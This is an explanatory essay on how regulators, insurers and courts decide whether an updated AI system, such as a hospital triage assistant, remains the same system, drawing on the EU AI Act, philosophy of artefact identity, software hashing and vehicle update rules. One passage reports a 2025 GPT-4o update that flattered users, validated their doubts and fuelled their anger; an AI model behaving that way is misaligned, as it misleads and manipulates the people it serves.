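# When a Deployed AI System Changes: What Counts as the Same System for Certification and Liability

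## What changes in a deployed AI system, and why its identity matters

A regulator approves an AI system after tests, an insurer sets a premium for it, a hospital buys it under warranty, or a court finds that it was defective. Each decision is about the system as it stood on a particular date, but the system keeps changing. Its maker retrains it, the customer adjusts a setting, a supplier replaces a part, and some months later the software running under the same name may behave differently from the version that was examined. Whether the earlier decision still applies depends on whether the system now running still counts as the same one for that purpose.

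Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes how a dispute over whether a system is still the same can arise. A company supplies a hospital's emergency department with a system that sorts patients into low and high priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease then affects older patients most, and the people arriving no longer resemble those in the development data. The company repeatedly retrains the model overnight for about a month, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes through a programming interface, outside the company's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the company insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians think it is substantially different and want a full reassessment, which would be costly. Twelve institutions in the country hold licences for the system.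 Ferrario notes that liability to third parties, regulatory compliance and insurance cover all depend on whether the changed system counts as the same one.

### Providers, deployers and the baseline

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the company in this story is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. According to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider states this purpose in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and its sales material, so a sales brochure can help define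 the intended purpose.

Many providers license the model inside their product from another firm, the supplier. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the general-purpose model and the system around it are regulated separately, and that different companies may be responsible for each. The number of systems can also be disputed. When one program assigns work to three specialist programs, Nannini and colleagues count either one system or four, depending on whether anyone also sells the specialists separately.

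Judging whether a system has changed requires a baseline, an earlier state to compare it with. For a high-risk system in the EU, the baseline comes from the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale that the system meets the legal requirements. The provider has some control over this baseline. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), treats the breadth of that first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines which later changes count as foreseen. A general-purpose chat system has usually had no such assessment, so it lacks this baseline. An insurer's baseline is the system the customer described when applying for cover, and a court's is the system that was running on the day of the injury. One product can easily have three or four baselines with different dates.

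### The layers that can change

Retraining alters a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, but the product can keep the same name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch in May 2024. Each update involved new training, and the name stayed the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went wrong. The version it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and had not proactively announced it. Its evaluations and a trial on a small number of users had generally looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing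 instructions that the software sends to the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, so within a week users had met three different combinations of weights and instructions under one name.

The system prompt belongs to the scaffolding: the software around the model, with its instructions, tools, retrieval sources, filters and control code. Changes there can be just as noticeable. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse, and in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* the company traced the complaints to three changes:

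- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.
- On 26 March it shipped code that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, and the assistant carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen its course.
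- On 16 April it added an instruction that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests afterwards included one with a 3% drop.

Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. In a post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the faults lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves.

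Some designers deliberately keep the weights fixed and let only the scaffolding evolve. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes this for software agents in credit scoring, a field where the EU's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. A digest, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, identifies the model behind every decision, while a gate tests each change to the surrounding software and logs whether the change passed. The gate and its log have been built, but the fingerprinting is only a design so far because the simulation didn't include a model. Such a fingerprint would have stayed the same through all three of Anthropic's changes.

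Two deployed systems can use the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two configurations. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the safeguards in the earlier Fable 5 pass some risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A Fable 5 customer can therefore get answers from two models, and if Anthropic changed which requests the safeguards pass on, a different model would answer some questions even though neither model had been retrained.

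A supplier can also withdraw its model entirely. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it intends to stop providing models to Cursor, a programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the last day (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Developers who rely on those models through Cursor had no part in the decision.

A deployed system with memory changes as it is used, without a new release or new weights, because it stores information and reads it again later. Nannini and colleagues list memory that builds up across sessions among the risks that the draft European standards for the AI Act do not cover, because it can change a system beyond what the assessors examined. They say the same of agents that find and connect to tools outside their original catalogue. It is less clear how much memory matters in practice. OpenAI saw cases in which users' stored memory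 made GPT-4o's flattery worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

A deployed system's surroundings also change, including the people it serves and the instruments and databases that supply its inputs. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how engineers watch for this by comparing recent inputs with reference data, often the data used to train the current model. They call it drift when the two diverge. The word also covers a gradual change in the system's own behaviour or performance, with or without a deliberate update. Robots are subject to more outside causes of change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes new sensors, different payloads, a rearranged workspace and changes to the network among the events that call for a fresh check, and warns that a claim about a deployed system can stop being valid without any obvious failure.

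Responsibilities can also change. CERRE treats a change in human oversight, or a transfer of control from provider to deployer, as a separate layer. The original provider may not learn that its system has changed. CERRE finds no direct duty in the AI Act for a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a firm that offers its system to many customers over the internet may have little idea what they have done with it.

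### A triage assistant and six changes

Suppose a provider builds an assistant for emergency departments. It runs on a language model that the provider licenses from a supplier and trains further on hospital data. The assistant reads each patient's intake notes, vital signs and a risk score from another firm's system, then assigns an urgency score. Patients who score above a cut-off go to the front of the queue, and a nurse can overrule the result. A regulator approves the assistant for this purpose on a particular date. Six things may happen afterwards.

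| Change | What happens | Layer | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The provider retrains the assistant every month on fresh data of the same kind | Weights | Provider |
| B | The hospital lowers the urgency cut-off on a settings page | Settings | Deployer |
| C | The supplier swaps the underlying language model | Supplied model | Supplier |
| D | The assistant accumulates six months of notes in memory | Memory | The assistant, through use |
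| E | The assistant gains a tool that books scans | Scaffolding | Provider, or the hospital if the product allows it |
| F | Another firm recalibrates the system that feeds the assistant its risk scores; nothing in the assistant changes | Surrounding data | Provider of the other system |

Several of these changes closely resemble CERRE's stylised cases, one of which concerns a tool that ranks job applicants. Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, as in A, may slightly shift the tool's performance between demographic groups. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, as in B, can change the risk even if the code and training data stay the same. In the hospital, a lower cut-off means that a patient who would have waited yesterday is treated as urgent today with the same score, and the fast queue gets longer for everyone in it. A newer underlying model, as in C, may alter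 accuracy significantly, and the firm that swaps the model may not know that a hospital depends on it.

In D, the six months of notes might include a remark that one consultant usually downgrades chest pain in young patients, and that remark could begin to affect the scores of patients the consultant never sees. A list of components would not show this change unless it also covered the memory. The scan tool in E, by contrast, is a visible addition, and with it the assistant starts to act rather than only advise.

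For F, CERRE describes a surgical pathway in which four systems from different vendors pass results to one another. The first system estimates risk before an operation. Its vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. A ward alarm later in the pathway uses the first system's risk classes to set its alert thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients. After the recalibration, the alarm may perform worse because its inputs no longer match those its makers used to validate it.

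These changes also make copies of the product differ. A second hospital with the same assistant will have its own cut-off and store of notes, and after six months the two installations may score the same patient differently. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish this variation between sites from variation over time. Both can occur within one service, since providers often test an update by sending a random share of users to the new version while the rest stay on the old one.

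### Three definitions, and the decisions that depend on them

Philosophers have long argued about what makes an artefact the same thing after repairs, and EU law has a test, substantial modification, for the change that turns an approved system into a new one. The answers in use for AI systems come down to three kinds of definition:

- Version-based: the system is the same as long as its recorded components are the same.
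- Envelope-based: the system is the same as long as every change stays inside a range that someone approved in advance.
- Behaviour-based: the system is the same as long as its measured behaviour stays within a stated tolerance of the baseline.

For a hospital that uses the triage assistant, at least five decisions depend on whether the changed assistant counts as the same system. The approval rests on tests of the baseline, so the hospital must know whether it may keep using the current version. The provider may refuse to honour the warranty once the hospital has altered the product. The insurer accepted the risk based on a description that becomes outdated as the assistant changes. If a patient is harmed, liability may depend on whether the cause was present at the sale or introduced later, and by whom. If a court or regulator has already found the assistant defective, unlawful or negligently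 operated, someone has to determine whether that finding still holds for the version that replaced it.

Freezing the system would avoid all five questions, but few hospitals could accept the consequences. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to updates because a frozen model becomes less suited to its surroundings as they change. CERRE warns against reading the law so broadly that providers stop improving their systems to avoid a new round of compliance. CERRE's members have an interest in that advice, since Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, but the compliance burden is real for small providers too. Updates also have drawbacks for users. Clinicians learn over months when to trust a tool, and Ferrario and Hatherley point out that this knowledge may apply only to a version no longer in use.

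The parties will not always want the same answer. In Ferrario's triage story, the provider says that nothing essential has changed, which spares it a reassessment. In his second case, a vendor offers face-recognition systems to two airports. Both systems use the same open-source models, but the vendor argues that the faster one is a substantially different product so that it can charge more for it. The triage provider could argue both ways about a single update. It would call the assistant the same system to keep its approval, but after a finding of fault it would have reason to call it a new one.

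## What makes an artefact the same thing over time

A hospital may ask whether its triage assistant is still the one it installed, which is a question about identity over time, or diachronic identity. A regulator may ask whether two hospitals are running the same assistant today, which is a question about sameness between copies at one time, or synchronic identity. The answers can differ because two copies may each change so gradually that the staff at each hospital never doubt they still have the same assistant, yet the copies end up very different from each other.

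Philosophers call a rule for deciding whether things are the same an identity criterion. It should be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Carrara and Gaio note in *Towards a Formal Account of Identity Criteria* that real criteria rarely have all the logical properties of identity, and that transitivity sometimes fails. Such failures also cause much of the difficulty in deciding whether changed software is still the same system.

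### Three tests and a ship

Plutarch says the Athenians preserved the ship in which Theseus had returned by replacing its decayed planks with "new and stronger timber", in the translation given in *The Ship of Theseus*. Philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. *Relative Identity* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) describes a complication Hobbes later added, in which someone keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The stronger timber matters for AI because retraining is also a repair meant to improve the thing repaired.

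If a thing stays the same only while it has the same parts, the ship built from the old planks is the original, and the restored ship stopped being Theseus's ship when the first plank was replaced. Under this rule, the triage assistant becomes a new system with every monthly retraining (change A) and when the supplier swaps the language model (C). It stays the same system when another firm recalibrates the risk score it receives (F), even if patients' urgency scores shift as a result. Hardly anyone wants a rule this strict, and most people agree that a ship is still the same ship after one plank is replaced. But identity is transitive, so if each replacement leaves the ship the same, it is still the same ship when none of the old planks are left. By the same reasoning, a provider could replace the whole assistant in monthly instalments and it would still count as the same system.

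Copying makes the test harder to apply to software. One set of planks can't make two ships, but a provider can install the same file in twelve hospitals and keep another copy to reload next year. *Relative Identity and the Number of Artifacts* (Carrara, 2009) gives the example of a word written twice, which is one word but two inscriptions. Similarly, twelve unmodified installations are one system if we count by file and twelve if we count by installation. Counting by file helps a regulator determine what a laboratory test covers, while a patient's lawyer needs to count by installation to identify the one that caused the harm.

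A different test is whether the object has an unbroken history. By this test, the restored ship is the original, because it never went out of existence while the carpenters worked on it. The assistant survives all six changes, provided that each one modifies the existing installation. This is permissive, since a provider could replace everything in the assistant, including its purpose, in small enough steps. The test is also too strict about gaps, since most people would say that a bicycle taken apart for a week and then reassembled is the same bicycle. Copies are another problem. All twelve installations have an unbroken history back to one release, so if each is identical to that release, then by transitivity they are identical to one another, however far their settings and memories have diverged.

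The remaining test is sameness of function. Both ships pass it, and so does any other vessel that does the same job. The assistant counts as the same system after retraining, a lower cut-off, a new underlying model and six months of notes, because it still assigns urgency scores. The tool that books scans (E) may give it a further function. However, a competitor's triage product also has the function of assigning urgency scores, so it passes the test too. The philosopher David Wiggins made a similar objection, that function is too coarse to mark out real kinds of artefact, because clocks all tell the time but work by radically different mechanisms.

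It is also unclear whether the designer or the user determines an artefact's function. An old flatiron now used as a doorstop has changed its function if function depends on use, but not if it depends on design. The same question would arise if a hospital began using urgency scores to plan its staffing. The AI Act's "intended purpose" is closer to the design view, since the provider states it.

### Function plus a way of working

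Carrara and Vermaas (2009), in *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds*, answer Wiggins by adding something to function. They call the result "function+". One candidate for the addition has two components:

- The operational principle is how the parts work together to achieve the purpose. An aircraft wing, for example, generates lift through its shape when it meets the air at an angle.
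- The normal configuration is the general arrangement that engineers agree best embodies the principle, such as a car with four wheels and a liquid-cooled engine at the front.

Artefacts that share both have what Carrara and Vermaas call technological identity, even if they differ physically, so two aeroplanes with different numbers of seats can qualify. They don't insist on this particular addition. Their subject is kinds of artefact, so two separate aeroplanes from one production line also pass the test.

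Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adapts the idea to AI. He finds that AI systems generally lack a normal configuration, because no patent or industry standard specifies how to build a spam filter or a sepsis predictor. What counts as working properly also depends on the setting. He replaces these engineering notions with trustworthiness, which he defines through explicit commitments, or "contracts", such as keeping accuracy above 90% or keeping the false-positive rate for every demographic group at or below 7.5%. Together, a system's contracts form its trustworthiness profile. A function, τ, measures how well the system meets the whole profile at a given time and gives a single number, its trustworthiness level.

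His two criteria apply to systems x and y that belong to the same kind and entered service at the same time, t₀:

- **Over time:** x at t₁ is the same system as x at t₂ if and only if it belongs to the kind at both times, its trustworthiness profiles at both times are equal, and τₓ(t₁) = τₓ(t₂).
- **At one time:** x and y are the same system at time t if and only if both belong to the kind, their trustworthiness profiles are equal, and τₓ(t) = τᵧ(t).

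Whether a system belongs to the kind depends on its "techno-function", a description of what it does and with what resources. This description can be broad or narrow. If the assistant's function is "to support emergency triage", the scan-booking tool may fall within it, but the tool probably falls outside a narrower function such as "to predict an urgency score from intake notes, vital signs and a risk score".

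On this account, a system can remain the same when its components are replaced. The supplier can swap the language model, and the assistant remains the same system if its function, profile and level hold. The recalibration in F can end the assistant's identity if it lowers the assistant's level, even though nobody has changed the assistant itself. Ferrario also applies the criterion to his story of the triage system that its provider retrained during an outbreak. The new fairness constraints and explanations altered the profile, so the system was no longer the same unless its contracts had provided for them in advance. Stable accuracy would not be enough to support the provider's claim that nothing essential had changed.

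### When performance moves

Ferrario proposes that levels should come in steps. Otherwise, requiring equal levels would seem far too strict, since a deployed system's accuracy is never constant and an improvement would break the equality just as a decline would. In his toy example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 when accuracy is at least 0.9, 0.5 when it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9, and 0 otherwise. A rise in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.97 therefore leaves the level at 1.

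The steps remove most of the problem. However, retraining that raises accuracy from 0.85 to 0.92 still produces a new system, because it moves the system from level 0.5 to level 1. A fall from 0.901 to 0.899 also produces a new system, though a nurse would not notice the difference. For real systems, Ferrario proposes a composite of several measures, which tolerates a temporary dip in one while the others stay high. This avoids needless reassessments, but high overall accuracy can then hide worse treatment of one group of patients.

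Ferrario refers to "compatible" levels in the introduction to his 2025 paper, but his formal definition requires equal levels because closeness isn't transitive. If the definition were loosened to accept a difference of two percentage points, a version at 95% would be the same system as one at 93%, and the version at 93% would be the same as one at 91%, but the versions at 95% and 91% would be different systems. Carrara and Soavi (2014), however, hold in *Artifact Kinds, Identity Criteria, and Logical Adequacy* that gradual approximation can repair such a criterion, and that a lack of transitivity alone doesn't discredit artefacts as real things.

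A simpler repair for legal purposes is to compare every later state with a fixed baseline and set a floor instead of requiring equality. Say the regulator approved the assistant at 93% and set the floor at 91%. All versions at or above 91% then count as the same system under that approval. This relation is transitive, an improved version still qualifies, and a series of small declines cannot take the system below the floor unnoticed. However, the floor protects only the property it measures, so a floor on the risk model's accuracy would not protect the ward alarm in CERRE's surgical example.

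Another difficulty with the criterion over time is that the formula compares only two moments. Ferrario describes a fitness app whose level fell because a bug gave some users worse workouts. Engineers replaced the model and kept the profile, and tests showed that the level had returned to its starting point. By the formula, the repaired app is the same system as the app before the fault. Ferrario says that it did not persist, and that the company has at least a metaphysical case for selling it as new. He likewise counts a watch that someone dismantles and reassembles as a different watch.

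To get that result, the definition would have to require an equal level throughout the interval. A hospital would then have a new triage system after any weekend of poor performance, even if the system was fully repaired. That seems wrong for an approval, where the pressing question is whether the assistant is safe to use again, though the poor performance would matter a great deal to a patient harmed during that weekend.

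### Twelve hospitals and one incident

Ferrario claims that the AI Act already contains an implicit test of identity over time for high-risk systems. The conformity assessment fixes the purpose and the requirements, monitoring after sale checks that the system still meets them, and a "substantial modification" turns it into what the Act's recitals call a new AI system. This test closely resembles his own criterion, with two differences. The Act gives a condition under which a system stops being the same, whereas his condition is both necessary and sufficient for it to remain the same. The Act also does not combine its requirements into a single level, which is arguably a strength because a provider cannot offset a breach of one requirement with a good result on another.

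Ferrario also claims that the Act has no test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same at a given time. Stand-alone systems are those that are high-risk because of their use, not because they belong to a product covered by other EU safety legislation. Product laws sometimes have their own rule. If the triage assistant is also a medical device, for example, EU device law bases equivalence on technical, biological and clinical similarity. But Ferrario points out that such rules compare whole products, and an AI component may need a different test.

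The gap matters when one of the twelve hospitals with the triage system reports a serious incident. The authorities must decide whether a warning, a return to an earlier version or a withdrawal should extend to the other eleven. Treating the installations as separate systems could leave the same fault in eleven emergency departments, while treating them as one could take a working tool away from hospitals whose installations never had the fault. The decision is harder when resellers sell the same system under several names, because its incident records may be split between those names.

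Under Ferrario's criterion, an auditor would compare purpose, then profile, then current level, and treat a mismatch at any stage as a reason not to carry the evidence over. This can go badly wrong when the evidence is an incident report. Suppose the fault has lowered the measured level at the hospital that reported it, while the other eleven still test well. The reporting hospital's system now counts as different from the others, although all twelve may run the same weights and the fault may not have appeared elsewhere. A warning should go to every hospital that uses the shared component, so sameness of parts is the better guide here, even though it fails as a general test.

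### Evidence instead of identity

A sceptic could conclude that regulators and courts need only ask whether the old evidence still supports the old decision, and that they need no theory of identity. This view derives from Derek Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters in the survival of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to the ship of Theseus, suggesting that some relation other than identity might explain equally well why the owner of the original ship is entitled to both later ones.

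EU medicines law offers a practical model, which Ferrario reads as a loose test of sameness. An applicant can omit toxicological tests and clinical trials if, among other conditions, its product is "essentially similar" to an authorised medicine with the same therapeutic use. The equivalence rule for medical devices likewise lets a manufacturer use clinical data from another device, and neither rule requires anyone to decide that the two products are the same product.

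This approach can also allow separate decisions about each piece of evidence, whereas a judgement about identity gives a single yes or no. When the supplier swaps the triage assistant's language model, the hospital can repeat the accuracy tests but keep its evidence that nurses understand the screen. Even under Ferrario's own audit checklist, an auditor who finds that a system is the "same" must still record which tests, documents and corrective actions can be reused, for how long, and what would trigger a new check.

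The best reply to the sceptic is that evidence can carry over completely while rights and duties do not. The maker of the similar medicine still has to apply for its own authorisation. If a rival copied the triage assistant file for file, every test result would apply to the copy, but the original provider would owe the rival's customers no warranty. Compensation depends on which product harmed the patient and who supplied it, and later test results don't change that. But the sceptic seems largely right about routine updates to an approved system, because once the purpose and requirements are fixed, a regulator mostly needs to know whether the evidence still holds.

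An intermediate view is that sameness is always relative to some description. The philosopher Peter Geach held that two things can be the same F but different Gs. Carrara reports this claim about artefacts, using the example of Theseus's original ship and the reassembled one, which are the same collection of planks but not the same ship. In one of Geach's own examples, a lord consults the same herald on two successive days, but a different man holds the office on the second day. Similarly, after a supplier replaces the model in a hospital's triage assistant, the assistant may be the same product under the purchase contract but a different system under the approval.

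Carrara rejects one popular argument for this view. We can't say how many things are on a table without specifying whether we are counting packs or cards, and relativists infer that identity also varies with the description. Carrara replies that the noun only settles what is being counted, and that ordinary identity is enough once that is settled. By his reasoning, the approved system and the purchased product would be two things with different conditions for survival, rather than one thing that is both the same and different depending on the description.

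A court could leave that philosophical dispute unsettled, because under either theory it must specify what it is comparing and for what purpose. But a provider could claim both that an update left the system the same and that it created a new one, without contradicting itself, as long as it used a different description of the system each time. To prevent this, the statute or contract must specify which description applies before any legal dispute begins.

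## Defining the system by its version or its line of descent

Software engineers usually determine whether two systems are the same by comparing lists of their components. The provider names every component and computes a fingerprint, or hash, for each one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 64 characters in one common scheme. The same file always produces the same string, and a file that differs by a single character will almost certainly produce a different one.

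Let L(t) be the list of the system's components and their hashes at time t. Under the strict version-based definition, the system at t₁ is the same as the system at t₂ if and only if L(t₁) = L(t₂). Adding a component, removing one or changing a single hash therefore makes a new system.

This is the test of sameness of parts, applied to files. Under it, a system can return: if the provider reloads last month's files, last month's system is running again. Ferrario, by contrast, held that his repaired fitness app had not persisted through its fault. But a hash shows only that two files differ, not how much. Correcting a comma in the instructions and switching to a completely different language model each produce one mismatch.

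### What the list must contain

A list for the triage assistant would need at least the following entries.

| Component | What the provider records | Why it may be missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the file that is actually running | The supplier runs the model on its own servers and gives customers only a name |
| Instructions and control code | Hashes of the system prompt, filters and program code | Seldom missing, since engineers already track versions of code |
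| Tools | Each tool's code, description and permissions | Another company runs the tool and can change it without notice |
| Settings | The urgency cut-off, the reasoning effort, the randomness of answers | Hospital staff change them on a settings page |
| Retrieval data | The guidelines and documents that the assistant looks up | The provider treats them as content, not software |
| Memory | The notes stored at each hospital | It changes with every use and may contain patient data |
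| Serving software | The programs and chips that run the model, and the precision of its numbers | A different team or company operates them |

A provider is most likely to omit the last four, because they can all change without a new release. Serving software is the least obvious of them. To save memory, an operator can round a model's weights to fewer digits, and the rounded model may score some patients differently. If the list includes only the hash of the original file, that hash will still match after the rounding.

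The supplier's model is a bigger problem because the provider never receives the weights and so can't compute a hash for them. The provider has to record the supplier's label and trust the supplier to change it whenever the model changes. The list alone can't reveal an unannounced swap, though tests of the model's answers sometimes can.

Nannini and colleagues want providers of agents, meaning AI systems that carry out chains of actions with outside tools, to start from an exhaustive inventory of external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A customer-service agent in their survey depends on a customer database, a ticketing system, a payment gateway, an email or chat service and a knowledge base. The provider can list all five but can fingerprint only those whose files it can read, and a payment company is unlikely to hand over its code.

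### How vehicle regulators handle an update

Vehicle regulators have worked with software versions for several years, and their rules are much more detailed than any yet written for AI agents. Their basic instrument is type approval, in which an authority tests a representative vehicle and approves the type, and the manufacturer can then sell any number of vehicles that conform to it. Because a car's software may change long after the sale, the UN's vehicle regulators added rules on updates, which took effect on 22 January 2021. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces the update rules in English, and EUR-Lex carries the EU regulation that made them part of EU type approval.

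A car needs approval under many UN regulations, each for a different system. For the software covered by each approval, the manufacturer defines an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the regulation's number. Steering equipment comes under Regulation 79, for instance, so its software has an R79SWIN. For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer keeps a register that auditors can inspect. It lists all the relevant software before and after every update, with the versions and hashes or similar data for checking that the files are intact.

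Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system. Regulation 156 requires it to consider whether the update adds, alters or switches on functions that were absent or disabled at approval, whether entries in the approval file will need changing, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. The answers lead to one of three outcomes:

| Effect of the update | What follows | RXSWIN |
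|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing that the approval depends on | The manufacturer documents the update and releases it | Stays the same |
| It changes an approved characteristic, but the vehicle still belongs to the approved type | The authority extends the approval, if necessary after new tests | Changes |
| It makes the vehicle a different type | The manufacturer needs a new approval | Changes |

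An update that corrects a misspelt word on the dashboard belongs in the first row, and one that makes the lane-keeping system steer harder probably belongs in the second. When the manufacturer notifies the authority of a change that affects technical performance or the required documents, the authority can also decide that the vehicle still complies and ask for nothing more.

The RXSWIN is therefore not a strict version number, because a manufacturer can modify approved software without changing it, provided that the modification leads to neither an extension of the approval nor a new approval. Two cars can show the same RXSWIN while their files have different hashes. The register records the exact identity of every file, and the RXSWIN marks the much rarer changes that affect the approval.

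This arrangement relies on manufacturers to classify their own updates honestly, so authorities examine the classification process as well as the car. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency describes this examination as an audit in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Manufacturers submit their management systems, and the agency interviews the people involved. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, but approvals of existing vehicle types stay valid if it expires.

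The rules are still incomplete. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, called for harmonised national laws so that manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to cars already on the road. Regulators are still deciding how software identification numbers apply to individual systems. The *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would add software identification provisions to thirteen regulations. It would also let a manufacturer apply for separate software approvals for registered cars and new ones, so that one car model could have two lines of software versions. In September 2026 the responsible UN working party deferred the amended text to its next session.

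The extensions also need better labels. An action plan from November 2025, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), proposes a numbering system for extensions that result from software updates, on the grounds that a manufacturer may have to show compliance at particular points in time, not only when the vehicle first goes on sale. A court would also need such a system to determine what was approved on the day of a crash.

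### Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, a system that can handle many driving tasks while the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take the wheel. According to Electrek (2026), the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems. The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands.

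Drivers in the United States already had a product called "FSD Supervised". RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* warns that the American and European systems are not comparable because they run different software versions with different functions. European authorities also approve a vehicle, including its software, before it goes on the road, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them afterwards. The shared name therefore doesn't show whether experience with the American version applies to the Dutch one.

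RDW therefore relied on evidence from Europe. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate on 16 June, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles drove in Europe with the system. RDW compared Tesla's figures for those vehicles with figures for recent Teslas without the system, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

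Outsiders would find it hard to check exactly which software passed. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) gives the version as 2026.3.6, but neither of RDW's explanations includes a version number, and RDW notes that it cannot always disclose the commercially sensitive information manufacturers share with it. Only someone with both the approved list and access to the car can easily check whether it runs an approved version.

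RDW also kept monitoring the system after approving it. It temporarily required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate further or impose measures based on those reports. By the time of the second explanation, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no incident that RDW considered relevant. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), is meanwhile assessing the system's safety in Finnish conditions. Even if the files in a Dutch and a Finnish car matched exactly, that would not show that the system is safe in Finland, because the roads are different.

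A trained driving system also makes it harder for the manufacturer to sort changes. If engineers change a few lines of conventional steering code, they can often work out which functions the change will affect. Retraining may slightly alter millions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how the car will behave at a particular junction. The manufacturer then needs new tests to find out whether the old test results still apply to the car.

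### One training run, one model

A much coarser approach treats everything a provider develops from one training run, before or after release, as a single model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which are not legally binding, take this approach to general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models that companies build into many products. The guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives the model its general abilities. Under this rule, all five of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, including the one that made it flatter users, would count as the same model if they came from one pre-training run.

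This makes administrative sense because the AI Act requires the provider of such a model to keep technical documentation up to date. If successive versions count as one model, a provider that fine-tunes its model every few weeks can update the same file instead of starting a new one each time.

The guidelines treat changes by other firms differently. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The firm's new duties cover only the modification.

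The triage provider would come nowhere near this. Suppose that the supplier trained its language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁵. The model has 100 billion weights, and each month the triage provider trains it further on 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) from hospital records. A standard estimate is six operations per weight per token, which gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

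That is about 1/170,000 of the threshold. Even if regulators added up the training from every month, the provider would take nearly 14,000 years to reach it. Yet the provider does this small amount of training specifically to change how the model scores patients.

Compute is a poor measure of changed behaviour because the same amount can produce very different results. With the same number of operations, the provider could teach the assistant to notice sepsis earlier or to dismiss chest pain in young patients. Some changes require no training, such as the lower reasoning effort and the limit on answer length that led to the complaints about Claude Code. A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute also rises with that compute. A modification that uses 10²⁴ operations passes the one-third mark for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ and falls far short of it for one trained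 with 3 × 10²⁵, regardless of how much it changes their answers.

These objections matter less for the Commission's purpose of deciding which firms must write documentation for a model. A firm can estimate its compute before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on which tests someone chooses to run, so it may be good enough for that purpose. But "same model" doesn't mean that a hospital can rely on last year's tests, because the guidelines are about models and the hospital uses a whole system.

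### Ten thousand systems or one

Suppose the triage provider issues one release a week and 200 hospitals use the assistant, each with its own memory. If the list leaves out memory and settings, all the hospitals run the same system in any given week, and strict version identity yields 52 systems a year. If the list includes memory, no two hospitals match:

52 releases × 200 hospitals = 10,400 systems a year

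That assumes the provider fingerprints each memory only once per release. If it did so daily, it would count 365 × 200 = 73,000 systems. No authority could assess so many separately. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for all complete vehicles and components, so even on the weekly count this one product would generate about a fifth as many cases. If each reassessment took two working days, the 10,400 cases would occupy about 95 people for a year.

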